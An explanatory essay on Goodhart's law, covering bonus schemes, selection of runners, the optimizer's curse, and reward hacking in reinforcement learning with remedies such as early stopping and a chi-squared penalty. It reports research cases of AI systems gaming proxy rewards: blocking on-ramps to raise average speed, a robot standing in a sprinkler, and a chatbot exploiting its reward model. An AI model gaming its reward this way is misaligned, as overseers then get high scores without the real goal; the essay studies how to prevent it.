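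A worker puts in amounts a₁ and a₂ of two kinds of effort. The employer's goal values them at (3, 4), so G = 3a₁ + 4a₂, but the measure rewards them at (4, 3), so M = 4a₁ + 3a₂. The worker receives a salary plus a bonus of b for each point of M, and effort costs the worker ½a₁² + ½a₂². One more unit of the first effort brings in 4b and costs about a₁, so the worker stops at a₁ = 4b, and likewise at a₂ = 3b. The surplus, which is the value to the employer minus the cost to the worker, is then

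3(4b) + 4(3b) − ½(16b² + 9b²) = 24b − 12.5b².

The surplus is largest at b = 0.96, where it equals 11.52. If the employer could dictate both efforts, the best choice would be 3 and 4, giving a surplus of 12.5. The imperfect measure therefore yields 92 per cent of the attainable surplus.

The same figure comes from the angle θ between the two lists of weights, drawn as arrows. Its cosine is the sum of the products of matching weights divided by the product of the arrows' lengths, here (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For any weights in this model, the best bonus achieves a share of cos²θ. One factor of cos θ arises because only part of the effort serves the goal, and the other because the employer responds by lowering the bonus, which reduces effort.

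| Weights in the measure | cos θ | Best bonus | Efforts | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 3 and 4 | 100% |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.84 and 2.88 | 92% |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 and 0 | 36% |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0% |

The measure (4, 3) produces a reversal, because it ranks one unit of the first effort above one unit of the second and the goal ranks them the other way. So a proxy can be hackable and still be worth paying for.

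The harm a poor measure does depends on the size of the bonus the employer attaches to it. With (5, 0) the surplus is 15b − 12.5b², which reaches a maximum of 4.5, falls to zero at a bonus of 1.2 and is negative beyond that, while recorded performance keeps rising. A perfectly aligned measure can also lead to overwork, but the surplus does not disappear until the bonus reaches 2.

### Shared luck, risk and difficulty

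The angle describes how effort affects M and G, but the two can be correlated for other reasons. Gibbons, following Baker, gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may be highly correlated, but earnings reflect only short-run actions. A manager paid for earnings has no reason to attend to the long run, however closely earnings and share price moved together in the past.

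Suppose each kind of effort varies independently between workers with a standard deviation of 1, and luck with a standard deviation of 20 is added to both G and M. The measure (5, 0) has a correlation of about 0.98 with the goal if the same luck affects both, while the measure (4, 3) has a correlation of only about 0.06 if separate luck affects each. Yet a bonus on (4, 3) would secure 92 per cent of the surplus and a bonus on (5, 0) would secure 36 per cent, because the worker's effort doesn't affect luck. Gibbons concludes that alignment matters more than noise.

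That conclusion depends on a worker who doesn't mind risk. Most people would want compensation for pay that swings with luck, which makes a noisy measure expensive to use. In the standard version of the model, the share of the surplus becomes

cos²θ / (1 + rσ²/L²),

where r is the worker's aversion to risk, σ is the standard deviation of the luck in M and L is the length of the measure's arrow. With r = 0.1, σ = 20 and L = 5, the share for (4, 3) falls from 92 to about 35 per cent. A noise-free (5, 0) would do slightly better. For a given amount of noise a smaller angle is still an advantage, but an employer may reasonably prefer a quiet measure to a better-aligned one.

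The difficulty of the tasks matters as well. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, proves that when a risk-averse worker faces a noisy measure, the aligned measure is reliably better than others with the same ratio of signal to noise only if all tasks are equally costly and don't affect one another. Even without risk, the plain angle can mislead when costs differ. Suppose the second effort now costs 2a₂², four times as much as before. The attainable surplus drops to 6.5, because the ideal amount of the second effort is now only 1. The measure (5, 0) still secures 4.5, so its share rises from 36 to 69 per cent. The angle between the weights has not changed, but neglecting the second task now loses less surplus.

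An employer who can't improve the measure can sometimes choose a different worker. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) uses a model to show that firms do best to hire managers who themselves favour whatever the firm measures poorly. The firm can then tie pay strongly to what it measures well without the manager neglecting the rest. This could explain why some companies with environmental and social commitments tie little of the chief executive's pay to them, but hire chief executives who care about them.

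### How often the true reward falls

The pay model has smooth costs and only two kinds of effort, but Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar angle for systems that make many decisions in sequence. They treat each reward function as a long list of numbers, remove the part that no change of policy can affect, and measure the angle between what remains of the true reward and what remains of the proxy. The angle is zero exactly when the two rank all policies identically.

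Karwowski and colleagues ran their experiments in small artificial environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff the system could slip off, branching trees, and environments of up to 512 situations connected at random. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random. They called one the true reward and built ten proxies by mixing in more and more of the other. They then increased the optimisation pressure, which moved the system from nearly random behaviour towards the best policy under the proxy.

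This produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments the true reward ended below an earlier peak, and in the rest it was highest at full pressure. The figure depends on which environments and mixtures the experimenters chose, so it does not estimate how often real proxies fail. It also includes falls of any size, even those that left the system far better than at the start. Deliberately flawed proxies may fare worse. Skalse and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Pan and colleagues wrote such proxies by hand and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

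The falls have a geometric explanation, which the weights from the pay model can illustrate. Suppose a runner has at most 10 hours a week for sprints and long runs. The goal, G, gains 3 points for each hour of sprints and 4 for each hour of long runs, while the measure, M, gains 4 and 3. Starting from zero hours, she always changes her plan in the direction that raises M fastest, so she adds 4 hours of sprints for every 3 of long runs. She reaches the limit at about 5.7 hours of sprints and 4.3 of long runs, where M is 35.7 and G is 34.3. From there she can raise M only by swapping long runs for sprints, and each hour she swaps adds a point to M and takes one from G. She ends with 10 hours of sprints, an M of 40 and a G of 30.

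With a different limit, the same measure does no harm. If she can do up to 6 hours each of sprints and long runs, she reaches the sprint limit first and can then raise M only by adding long runs, which also raises G. The angle between measure and goal is about 16 degrees in both cases, so we can't tell from a small angle alone whether the goal will fall.

In reinforcement learning, the frequencies with which a policy takes each action correspond to the hours, and they have limits because no frequency can be negative. The possible policies form a solid with flat walls, and the policies without randomness are at its corners. Inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction raises the true reward whenever the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. At a wall the path has to turn, and the true reward may start to fall if that angle is larger than the angle between the proxy and the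 line perpendicular to the wall. The 10-hour limit meets this condition, with angles of 16 and 8 degrees, but the 6-hour limit on sprints does not, with angles of 16 and 37 degrees. Each further wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows with optimisation pressure.

### Stopping early

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. The designer supplies θ, an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. For each step, the system divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance moved through the space of frequencies. It stops before the first step for which this ratio is below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow.

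For the runner, sin θ is 0.28 and the length is 5, so the threshold is 1.4. Her first stretch gains 5 points per unit of distance, so she continues to the 10-hour limit. There, swapping an hour of long runs for sprints gains 1 point over a distance of 1.41, or 0.71 per unit. This is below the threshold, so she stops at the limit, where G peaks. Under the separate 6-hour limits, the second stretch gains 3 points per unit, which is above the threshold, so she continues.

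Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the true reward does not fall before the stopping point. If the proxy gains per unit of distance also shrink along the path, as they do when the system always takes the steepest way up, the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. In their experiments, the stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward.

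Its cost comes from guarding against every goal within the angle, when only one of them is the real one. If the runner's goal had been the measure itself, she would have stopped at 35.7 points with 40 available. An earlier version of the paper, by Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), breaks down the true reward lost by environment. These are the figures for one of its two training methods, and those for the other are similar:

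| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with random rewards | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% |

Since the true reward fell in fewer than a fifth of the experiments, a designer who always stopped early would often give up a good deal of reward to prevent a fall that would not have happened. The rule suits cases where a fall would be very harmful, or where θ is small, as the losses were also lower when θ was small.

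Applying the rule outside such small environments would be harder. It requires knowing how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and estimating this from trial runs can take a lot of resources and give noisy results. The designer also needs a reliable value of θ, perhaps from experts who judge a sample of the system's behaviour against the true goal. If the real angle is larger than the one supplied, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the true reward falls as far as it would without the rule.

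## When test conditions differ from conditions of use

A coach who picks a marathon runner by 100-metre times can choose badly even when every time is accurate. Suppose every runner has a speed and an endurance, each out of 100. The sprint score is 0.8 times speed plus 0.2 times endurance, and the marathon score is 0.2 times speed plus 0.8 times endurance. Dee and Eli are members of the public, while Fay and Gus are elite athletes:

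| Runner | Speed | Endurance | Sprint | Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 30 | 20 | 28 | 22 |
| Eli | 50 | 60 | 52 | 58 |
| Fay | 95 | 75 | 91 | 79 |
| Gus | 75 | 95 | 79 | 91 |

The correlation between the two race scores is 0.93, and the sprint ranks five of the six possible pairs in the same order as the marathon. The only pair it gets wrong is Fay and Gus, and a coach who wants to win will be choosing between those two.

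Describing a runner by only two abilities is a simplification, but a few numbers can predict performance well. Emig and Peltonen (2020), in *Human running performance from real-world big data*, used about 1.6 million exercise sessions by some 14,000 runners to predict race times accurately from one index of aerobic power and one of endurance. Neither index measures sprinting speed, so their result doesn't support the particular weights used here.

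### How a correlation changes sign

The four runners can also be described by general fitness, F, which raises speed and endurance alike, and build, B, which raises speed and lowers endurance by the same amount. Speed is then F + B and endurance is F − B. Putting these into the weights gives

sprint = F + 0.6B and marathon = F − 0.6B.

Fitness pushes the two scores in the same direction and build pushes them apart. If F and B vary independently, the correlation between the scores is

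(Var F − 0.36 Var B) / (Var F + 0.36 Var B),

where Var stands for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the general public, some people train daily and others can't run for a bus, so fitness varies a great deal. With a standard deviation of 10 for fitness and 5 for build, the correlation is 0.83. Among elite athletes everybody is fit. If the standard deviation of fitness drops to 2 and that of build stays at 5, the correlation becomes −0.38.

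A member of the public who sprints 10 points better than average should therefore run the marathon about 8 points better than average. An elite athlete who sprints 5 points better than the squad's average should run the marathon about 2 points worse than the squad's average. The coach would do better to pick a squad member at random than to pick the fastest sprinter. Both races depend on speed and endurance in the same way in the two groups, and only the spread of fitness differs. Testing the measure on the general public would not have revealed this problem.

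### Evidence from the decathlon

Decathletes compete in ten events, including the 100 metres and the 1,500 metres, so their results show how the same people do at both. Physiologists expect a trade-off, because sprinting relies on fast muscle fibres that tire quickly and distance running relies on slower ones that resist fatigue. Van Damme and colleagues (2002) looked for it in the results of 600 world-class decathletes. Across the whole group, athletes who were better at one event tended to be better at every other. But among the 133 who scored more than 8,000 points, the correlation between performance in the 100 metres and the 1,500 metres was −0.21. They concluded that differences in general quality had hidden the trade-off in the whole group.

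Walker and Caddigan (2015), in *Performance trade-offs and individual quality in decathletes*, dispute this. They collected the best results of 611 American college decathletes and found that all 45 correlations between pairs of events were positive, from 0.2 to 0.84. They also argue that keeping only the top performers produces a negative correlation even where there is no trade-off. For example, the numbers on two dice are unrelated, but among throws that total 10 or more, a 4 on one die can appear only with a 6 on the other, and the correlation is −0.5. A threshold of 8,000 points works the same way, since an athlete with a slow 1,500 metres can pass it only by doing well in other events.

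Van Damme and colleagues had also compared pairs of events while holding the other eight constant. According to Walker and Caddigan, this removes too much of what the events have in common. Walker and Caddigan's method, which estimates an athlete's general quality and corrects for a known bias, gives a correlation of only −0.07 between the 100 metres and the 1,500 metres. By their estimate, changes in a decathlete's body that took 42.7 seconds off his 1,500 metres would add 0.064 seconds to his 100 metres. They warn against treating even this result as proof of a trade-off, because general quality mixes training and diet with the way an athlete's body works.

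The objection is strong if the question is whether a body built for speed is worse at endurance, or whether speed training would reduce a runner's endurance. It matters much less to a coach who is only choosing athletes. If a squad admits nobody below 8,000 points, the negative correlation within it is real, whatever produced it, and the coach should expect the better sprinters to be slightly worse over 1,500 metres. The correlation is only −0.21, so one event accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other.

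Not every selective group shows a negative correlation, either. *The Influence of the ACTN3 R577X Genotype on Performance* (2025), a study of national-level Brazilian decathletes, found a correlation of +0.46 between the same two events. The decathlon is also a mild test of the coach's problem, because its longest race lasts only a few minutes and its athletes are all-rounders. A squad of specialist sprinters and marathon runners would probably show a much stronger negative correlation.

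The sign can also change without any selection, if the coach already knows something else about the runners. Blythe and Király (2016), in *Prediction and Quantification of Individual Athletic Performance of Runners*, analysed 1.4 million performances by 164,746 British runners and found that below 5 kilometres, when two runners have the same time in one event, the one who is better at shorter events will probably be worse at longer ones. For example, if two runners have the same 800-metre time, the one who is faster over 400 metres will probably be slower over 1,500 metres. Above 5 kilometres the pattern reverses, and better times in the shorter events predict better times in the longer ones.

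### A formula outside its range

Runners often predict their time over one distance from their time over another with a formula that the American engineer Peter Riegel devised:

T₂ = T₁ × (D₂/D₁)^1.06.

T₁ is the known time over distance D₁, and T₂ is the predicted time over distance D₂. Because the exponent is 1.06, doubling the distance multiplies the time by 2.08 rather than 2. A 10-kilometre time of 40 minutes predicts a marathon time of 40 × 4.2195^1.06 = 184 minutes, or 3:04.

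The formula predicts that someone who runs 100 metres in 11 seconds will run a marathon in 11 × 421.95^1.06 = 6,671 seconds, or about 1:51. That is faster than the world record of 1:59:30, which Sabastian Sawe set in London in April 2026, as KBC's *Sabastian Sawe’s sub-two-hour marathon ratified by World Athletics* reports. In reverse, the formula converts Sawe's record into a 100 metres time of 11.8 seconds, so it would rank any 11-second sprinter above him.

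Riegel (1981), in *Athletic Records and Human Endurance*, fitted the formula to world records in running, swimming, cycling and other sports, and found that it held for efforts of about 3.5 to 230 minutes. He left out sprints because they involve "transient body processes", and noted that performances beyond 230 minutes fall off faster than the formula predicts.

Savaglio and Carbone (2000), in *Scaling in Athletic World Records*, found a break in the running records at about 150 to 170 seconds, roughly the time of a 1,000-metre race, which they took to be the point where the body changes its main source of energy. Blythe and Király doubt that every runner has such a break, because different people hold the records at different distances and some individuals slow down in the opposite pattern. Either way, a line fitted to endurance events can't be used to predict how a sprinter will do in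 a marathon.

The 40-minute 10 kilometres and the 3:04 marathon both lie inside Riegel's range, so one might expect that prediction to be safe. Vickers and Vertosick (2016), in *An empirical study of race times in recreational endurance runners*, tested the formula on ordinary runners, 2,303 of whom had filled in an online questionnaire. With an exponent of 1.07, it predicted times well up to the half marathon. For the marathon it was at least 10 minutes too fast for half of the runners. Vickers and Vertosick also built two models of their own, which add the runner's weekly training distance to one or two earlier race times, and compared all three on 156 runners whom they had kept out of the model-building:

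| Prediction of marathon time | 25th centile of error | Median error | 75th centile of error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegel's formula | 19:47 too fast | 10:09 too fast | 2:48 too fast | 19.5 min |
| One race and training distance | 9:55 too fast | 1:47 too fast | 6:28 too slow | 15.1 min |
| Two races and training distance | 7:31 too fast | 0:23 too slow | 7:20 too slow | 14.4 min |

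More than three-quarters of the runners were slower than Riegel's formula predicted. A prediction that is too fast does more harm than one that is too slow, because a runner who follows it will start too fast and then slow dramatically. A runner who starts too slowly can speed up later.

The questionnaire accompanied an article in the magazine *Slate* that criticised existing race predictors, so people disappointed by a predictor may have been more eager to answer. Vickers and Vertosick see no reason to expect such a bias. The formula's good results for the half marathon support their view but don't rule out the bias, since the disappointed readers may have been marathon runners in particular.

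Pace slows more with distance among ordinary runners than across world records. Riegel's exponents were 1.08 for the records of both men and women, and 1.05 to 1.06 for the records of men over 40. When Blythe and Király estimated an exponent for each runner, the median was 1.12, and 90 per cent of runners lay between 1.10 and 1.15. For someone who runs 10 kilometres in 40 minutes, an exponent of 1.12 predicts a marathon of 3:21, while 1.06 predicts 3:04. The difference is probably partly because world records are set by specialists, each at their best distance, whereas a recreational runner races every distance with the same body and the same training.

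Blythe and Király tested predictions across all distances from 100 metres to the marathon. They found a typical error of about 10 per cent for Riegel's formula and 5 per cent for their own method, which uses a runner's times at two other distances and those of similar runners. These figures include sprints, for which Riegel had not designed the formula, so they don't show how well it predicts marathons. But its marathon predictions can be far off even for a world-class endurance runner. Zersenay Tadese had run a half marathon in 58:23, then the best time in the world. The formula predicts a marathon of about 2:02 from that time, but his best was 2:10:41.

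### Tasks, populations and extremes

A sprint time fails to predict a marathon time because the two tasks differ. More 100-metre times won't help, because a sprint doesn't test endurance. The coach needs a measure closer to the task, such as a half-marathon time. If the task is the same but the people differ, as when a recreational runner's marathon time is predicted with an exponent fitted to record-holders, the coach can correct the exponent by collecting more race times from ordinary runners.

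Even when the task and the population stay the same, strong selection can pick out scores beyond the range that anyone has checked. Suppose a coach has compared sprint times with marathon times for 100 runners, and the sprint scores follow a normal distribution. The best of those 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the coach then picks the fastest of 3,000 runners from the same population, the winner will typically be about 3.5 standard deviations above it. Hardly any of the original 100 would have scored that high, so the coach is assuming that the relationship between sprint and marathon times still holds there. Such a high score may also be partly error, and how much of it is likely to be error depends on how the errors are distributed.

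Manheim and Garrabrant separate two reasons why the pattern may not continue. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the decision-maker has fitted too simple a version of it. Suppose a training plan of M kilometres a week yields G = 2M − 0.01M² points of marathon performance. Plans of 20, 40 and 60 kilometres yield 36, 64 and 84 points. A straight line fits these results with a correlation of 0.995, and a coach could easily conclude that every extra kilometre adds 1.2 points. In fact, performance peaks at 100 kilometres a week and falls to zero at 200, where the line predicts about 253 points.

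In a change in regime, the relation is different beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind, whose speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. More careful measurement can fix model insufficiency but not a change in regime. With enough plans between 20 and 60 kilometres, the coach could see that the gains were shrinking, but even perfect measurements of wind near the ground would give no information about how it behaves higher up.

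A target can also change people so that they no longer resemble the group on which the measure was tested. In a workout called Yasso 800s, runners repeat 800 metres several times and use the results to estimate their marathon time. A running coach's essay, *Goodhart's Law and the runner*, argues that this works for people who have trained for the marathon. Someone who skips long runs to train for the workout will be ready for a 5-kilometre race rather than a marathon, so the results will no longer give a good estimate of their marathon time.

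### What a correlation guarantees

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a limit on how far a reinforcement learning system can move from the conditions in which a proxy was checked before the proxy's good correlation with the goal stops being a safeguard. The same mathematics applies to any selection, and a simple version takes only a few lines.

Put M and G on scales where each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference distribution, and let r be their correlation there. G then splits into a part that M predicts and a remainder:

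G = rM + √(1−r²) Z,

where Z also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and has no correlation with M. Choosing by M changes the frequency of each case from p to q. The average of M rises by some gain, and the average of G changes by r times that gain plus √(1−r²) times the new average of Z. The danger comes from Z, because choosing by M may happen to favour cases where Z is low.

How low its average can fall depends on how much the frequencies have changed. The usual measure of this distance is

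χ² = Σ (q − p)²/p,

where χ² is read "chi-squared" and the sum runs over all cases. Since Z averages 0 under the old frequencies, its new average is the sum of (q − p)Z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, this cannot be lower than −√χ². Therefore

gain in G ≥ r × gain in M − √(1−r²) × √χ².

Suppose the scores on M follow a normal distribution and a coach keeps only the top half of the runners. Each remaining runner makes up twice as large a share of the group as before, so χ² is 1, and the average of M rises by 0.8. With r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain in G is 0.72 − 0.44 = 0.28. With r = 0.5, the bound is 0.40 − 0.87 = −0.47, so a gain in G is not guaranteed.

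The theorem that Laidlaw and colleagues prove has a slightly different form, because it corresponds to splitting M into a part that G predicts and a remainder:

gain in G ≥ (gain in M − √(1−r²) × √χ²) / r.

For the same example, this gives 0.40 at r = 0.9 and −0.13 at r = 0.5. Both bounds are correct, but theirs is the stronger one whenever it guarantees any gain at all. It does so when the gain in M exceeds √(1−r²) × √χ². For a coach who keeps only the runners with the highest M, that condition becomes much harder to meet as the selection gets stricter:

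| Share of runners kept | Gain in M | χ² | Correlation needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | 0.96 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 999 | 0.994 |

Few measures of anything important correlate with their goal at 0.96, so the bound usually guarantees nothing when selection is strong. Selection may still work, because the bound covers the worst relation between M and G that is consistent with the correlation, and someone who knows more about the relation can expect a larger gain. For example, if the relation is a straight line throughout and r = 0.5, keeping the top half raises G by 0.4, and keeping the top 1 per cent raises it by 1.3.

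The worst case is possible, however. Suppose G rises by 1.65 for each unit of M but drops by 2.87 at the average of M, as it might if runners above a certain speed had given up long runs. The correlation between M and G is still 0.5, yet selecting the top half by M lowers the average of G by 0.12. The drop would be obvious in a plot of the data.

If choosing by M leads to a case that never occurred in the check, p is zero for that case, χ² is infinite, and no correlation below 1 gives a guarantee. For example, a coach who has compared forecasts with results only for races up to the half marathon has no such guarantee for the marathon.

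### Keeping a system close to familiar conditions

Laidlaw and colleagues use the theorem to define and prevent reward hacking. They start from a *base policy*, a familiar way of behaving such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy reward to correlate with the true reward in the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained on the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. This standard is looser than that of Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of policies.

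In one experiment, a few self-driving cars influenced the flow of simulated traffic. The true reward was a short total commute, and the proxy was average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. A system trained on average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps. Cars already on the motorway then moved freely, which raised the average, while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation under normal driving did not cover such cases.

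As a remedy, the theorem suggests rewarding the system for its proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Chatbot developers already use such a penalty when they train on a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Their usual penalty, called KL, compares the actions that the trained policy and the base policy would take in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use χ² to compare how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a particular action there.

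They tried both in the traffic simulation and in four other environments. One system set restrictions in a simulated pandemic, with a proxy that left out the political cost. Another gave insulin to simulated diabetic patients, with a proxy that put too much weight on the price of insulin. A third was a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The last was a robot on a grid that had to water tomatoes, but also earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant appeared to be wet. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

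| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

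Optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all five environments, even though the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy in each. Adding the χ² penalty did better than the base policy in all five. The usual penalty made no real difference in the pandemic and insulin simulations. A system that gives slightly less insulin at each step always acts much like the base policy, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Comparing the situations that the system and the base policy reach detects this change.

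The chatbot answers only a single prompt, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations, and the small advantage there comes from χ² itself. If a response becomes a thousand times as frequent as under the base policy, it contributes 999 to the average under χ² but only about 7, the natural logarithm of 1,000, under KL. χ² therefore penalises behaviour that was very rare during the check much more heavily.

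These results probably overstate somewhat how well the penalties would work in practice. For each penalty, the table reports the strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who could measure the true reward that freely would have little need for a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the χ² penalty works over a fairly wide range of strengths, and their theory recommends a strength that depends on r. But to estimate r, a designer still has to measure the true reward on a sample of ordinary behaviour. The chatbot's "true" reward was also a model, and the researchers found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

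Staying close to the base policy also limits improvement more in some settings than in others. In the traffic and insulin simulations, the system with the χ² penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11 per cent, presumably because good policies there differ greatly from the base policy. No penalty of this kind can distinguish an unfamiliar policy that is much better from one that exploits the proxy.

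### Short tests of long tasks

When developers test an AI system on tasks that would take a person an hour and then give it projects that would take a person weeks, its test score may overstate how well it will do. Suppose a system completes 90 per cent of one-hour tasks. If a 20-hour project consists of 20 such tasks in a row and any failure ruins it, the system will complete only about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰) of these projects. The true figure could be higher if the system can find and repair its own mistakes, or lower if long projects require abilities that one-hour tasks don't test, such as keeping a plan consistent over many days.

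One way to summarise such tests is a *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The time horizon depends heavily on the reliability chosen. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, a system that completes half of all 10-hour tasks will reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of up to 3.2 hours, and 99 per cent only on tasks of less than 9 minutes. The 10-hour figure may be enough for an employer who can check every result and discard the failures, but one who has to rely on unchecked work would need to use a figure much closer to 9 minutes.

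Long tasks also take a lot of work to test, because somebody has to design each one and find out how long a skilled person takes. A test suite with hundreds of short tasks might contain only five that take more than a day. If the system completes three of the five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. Fitting one curve to tasks of all lengths gives a much narrower estimate, but at the long end that curve depends mostly on the short tasks. Adding more short tasks makes the estimate look more precise, whether or not the curve holds for tasks that take days.

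## How large errors limit selection

When a test's conditions match those of use and nobody games the measure, the discrepancy ξ is ordinary error, such as a runner having a good day or a judge marking too generously. How selective a coach can be then depends partly on the usual size of the errors, but more on how often very large errors occur and which options they affect.

Suppose the goal G and the error ξ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both contribute equally to the spread of the measure M = G + ξ, so on average half of any high score is goal and half is error. For example, runners with an M of 4 have an average G of 2.

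| Runners kept | Average G, choosing by M | Average G, choosing by G itself | Correlation of M and G among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 2.67 | 0.30 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.38 | 3.37 | 0.25 |
| Top 1 in a million | 3.50 | 4.95 | 0.18 |

A coach who takes the top 1 in 1,000 runners by M gets an average G of about 2.4, compared with 3.4 if the coach could see G. Stricter selection keeps raising the average G, but it also weakens the correlation between M and G among the selected runners. This is because runners who pass a high bar have nearly the same M, and most of the remaining differences in G are unrelated to M. So a weak correlation among the selected runners doesn't show that the coach has selected too strictly.

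### The optimizer's curse

The top 1 in 1,000 have an average M of about 4.8, twice their average G. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this kind of overestimate the *optimizer's curse*. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high on average, because picking the highest estimate favours options with large positive errors. Suppose ten training plans are all worth 50 points, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will average about 65, or about 75 if there are 100 such plans.

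The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected without it. In the normal case, the best estimate of the goal is

μ + k(M − μ), with k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)),

where μ is the expected G before the test and k is the reliability of the score. If all options have the same μ and k, shrinking lowers the coach's expectations but leaves the ranking alone, so the coach makes the same choice. The choice can change only if the options differ in reliability or in prior expectation:

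| Runner | M | μ | k | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal | 90 | 60 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Ida | 85 | 60 | 0.9 | 82.5 |
| Jo | 88 | 76 | 0.5 | 82 |

Hal has the highest score, but it comes from a single time trial. Ida's score comes from many trials, and Jo's squad has a much better average. Shrinking each score toward its squad's average therefore moves Hal from first to last.

Estimates often differ in reliability when a new option competes with the current one. A coach's current training plan has a long record, so its estimate needs little shrinking, while a new plan's estimate may need a lot. A coach who compares the raw estimates will replace good plans too often.

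### How extreme scores come to consist of error

Errors with the same standard deviation can have very different tails. Suppose half of a large group of runners are strong, with a G of 10, and half are ordinary, with a G of 0. The errors have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and they follow one of three distributions. The first is normal. The second is the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. The third is heavy-tailed: a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which doubling the size of a very large error makes it only about eight times rarer. The correlation between M and G is 0.71 in all three cases, and a random pick has an average G of 5. The table gives the average G of the runners who score above a threshold:

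| Threshold for M | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error | Share who pass with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 26% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 1.2% |
| 30 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 0.003% |

To score above 20, a strong runner needs an error above 10 and an ordinary runner needs one above 20. With normal errors, the larger error is about 700 times rarer, so nearly everyone who passes is strong. At a threshold of 30, the ratio is about 32,000. With Laplace errors, it is 17 at every threshold from 10 upwards. With heavy-tailed errors, it falls from 6.6 at a threshold of 20 to 1.4 at a threshold of 100. An ordinary runner is then almost as likely to pass as a strong one, so a score above 100 indicates a huge error but reveals little about the runner's ability.

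The same three outcomes hold more generally. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove this for a bounded goal and errors that are independent of it. Under extreme selection, the goal reaches its best attainable value if the errors are normal, plateaus if they are Laplace, and returns to the average of the unselected group if they are heavy-tailed, such as Student's t. A higher correlation between the measure and the goal delays the fall in the heavy-tailed case but doesn't prevent it.

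The eventual fall in the goal value can come too late to matter in practice. Gui and colleagues simulated choosing the best-scoring of up to 512 candidates, at six levels of correlation. When the errors had a t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom, the goal value peaked and then fell at every correlation level. With 30 degrees of freedom, it must eventually fall but was still rising at 512 candidates. Someone choosing among a few hundred options could treat such errors as light-tailed.

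### Conditions for success and failure

If the goal has no upper limit, its own tail matters too. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove one theorem about failure and one about success, both for errors that are independent of the goal. As the threshold t rises, the average goal of the options above it returns to the average of all options if:

- G has a finite average;
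- the error is *subexponential*, which means that for two independent errors the ratio P(ξ₁ + ξ₂ > x) / P(ξ > x) approaches 2 as x grows;
- the tail of G is lighter than that of the error by enough that tᵖ P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) approaches 0 for some p above 1.

Under the second condition, when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost always makes up most of it. For the same reason, if the third condition also holds, a very large M consists almost entirely of error.

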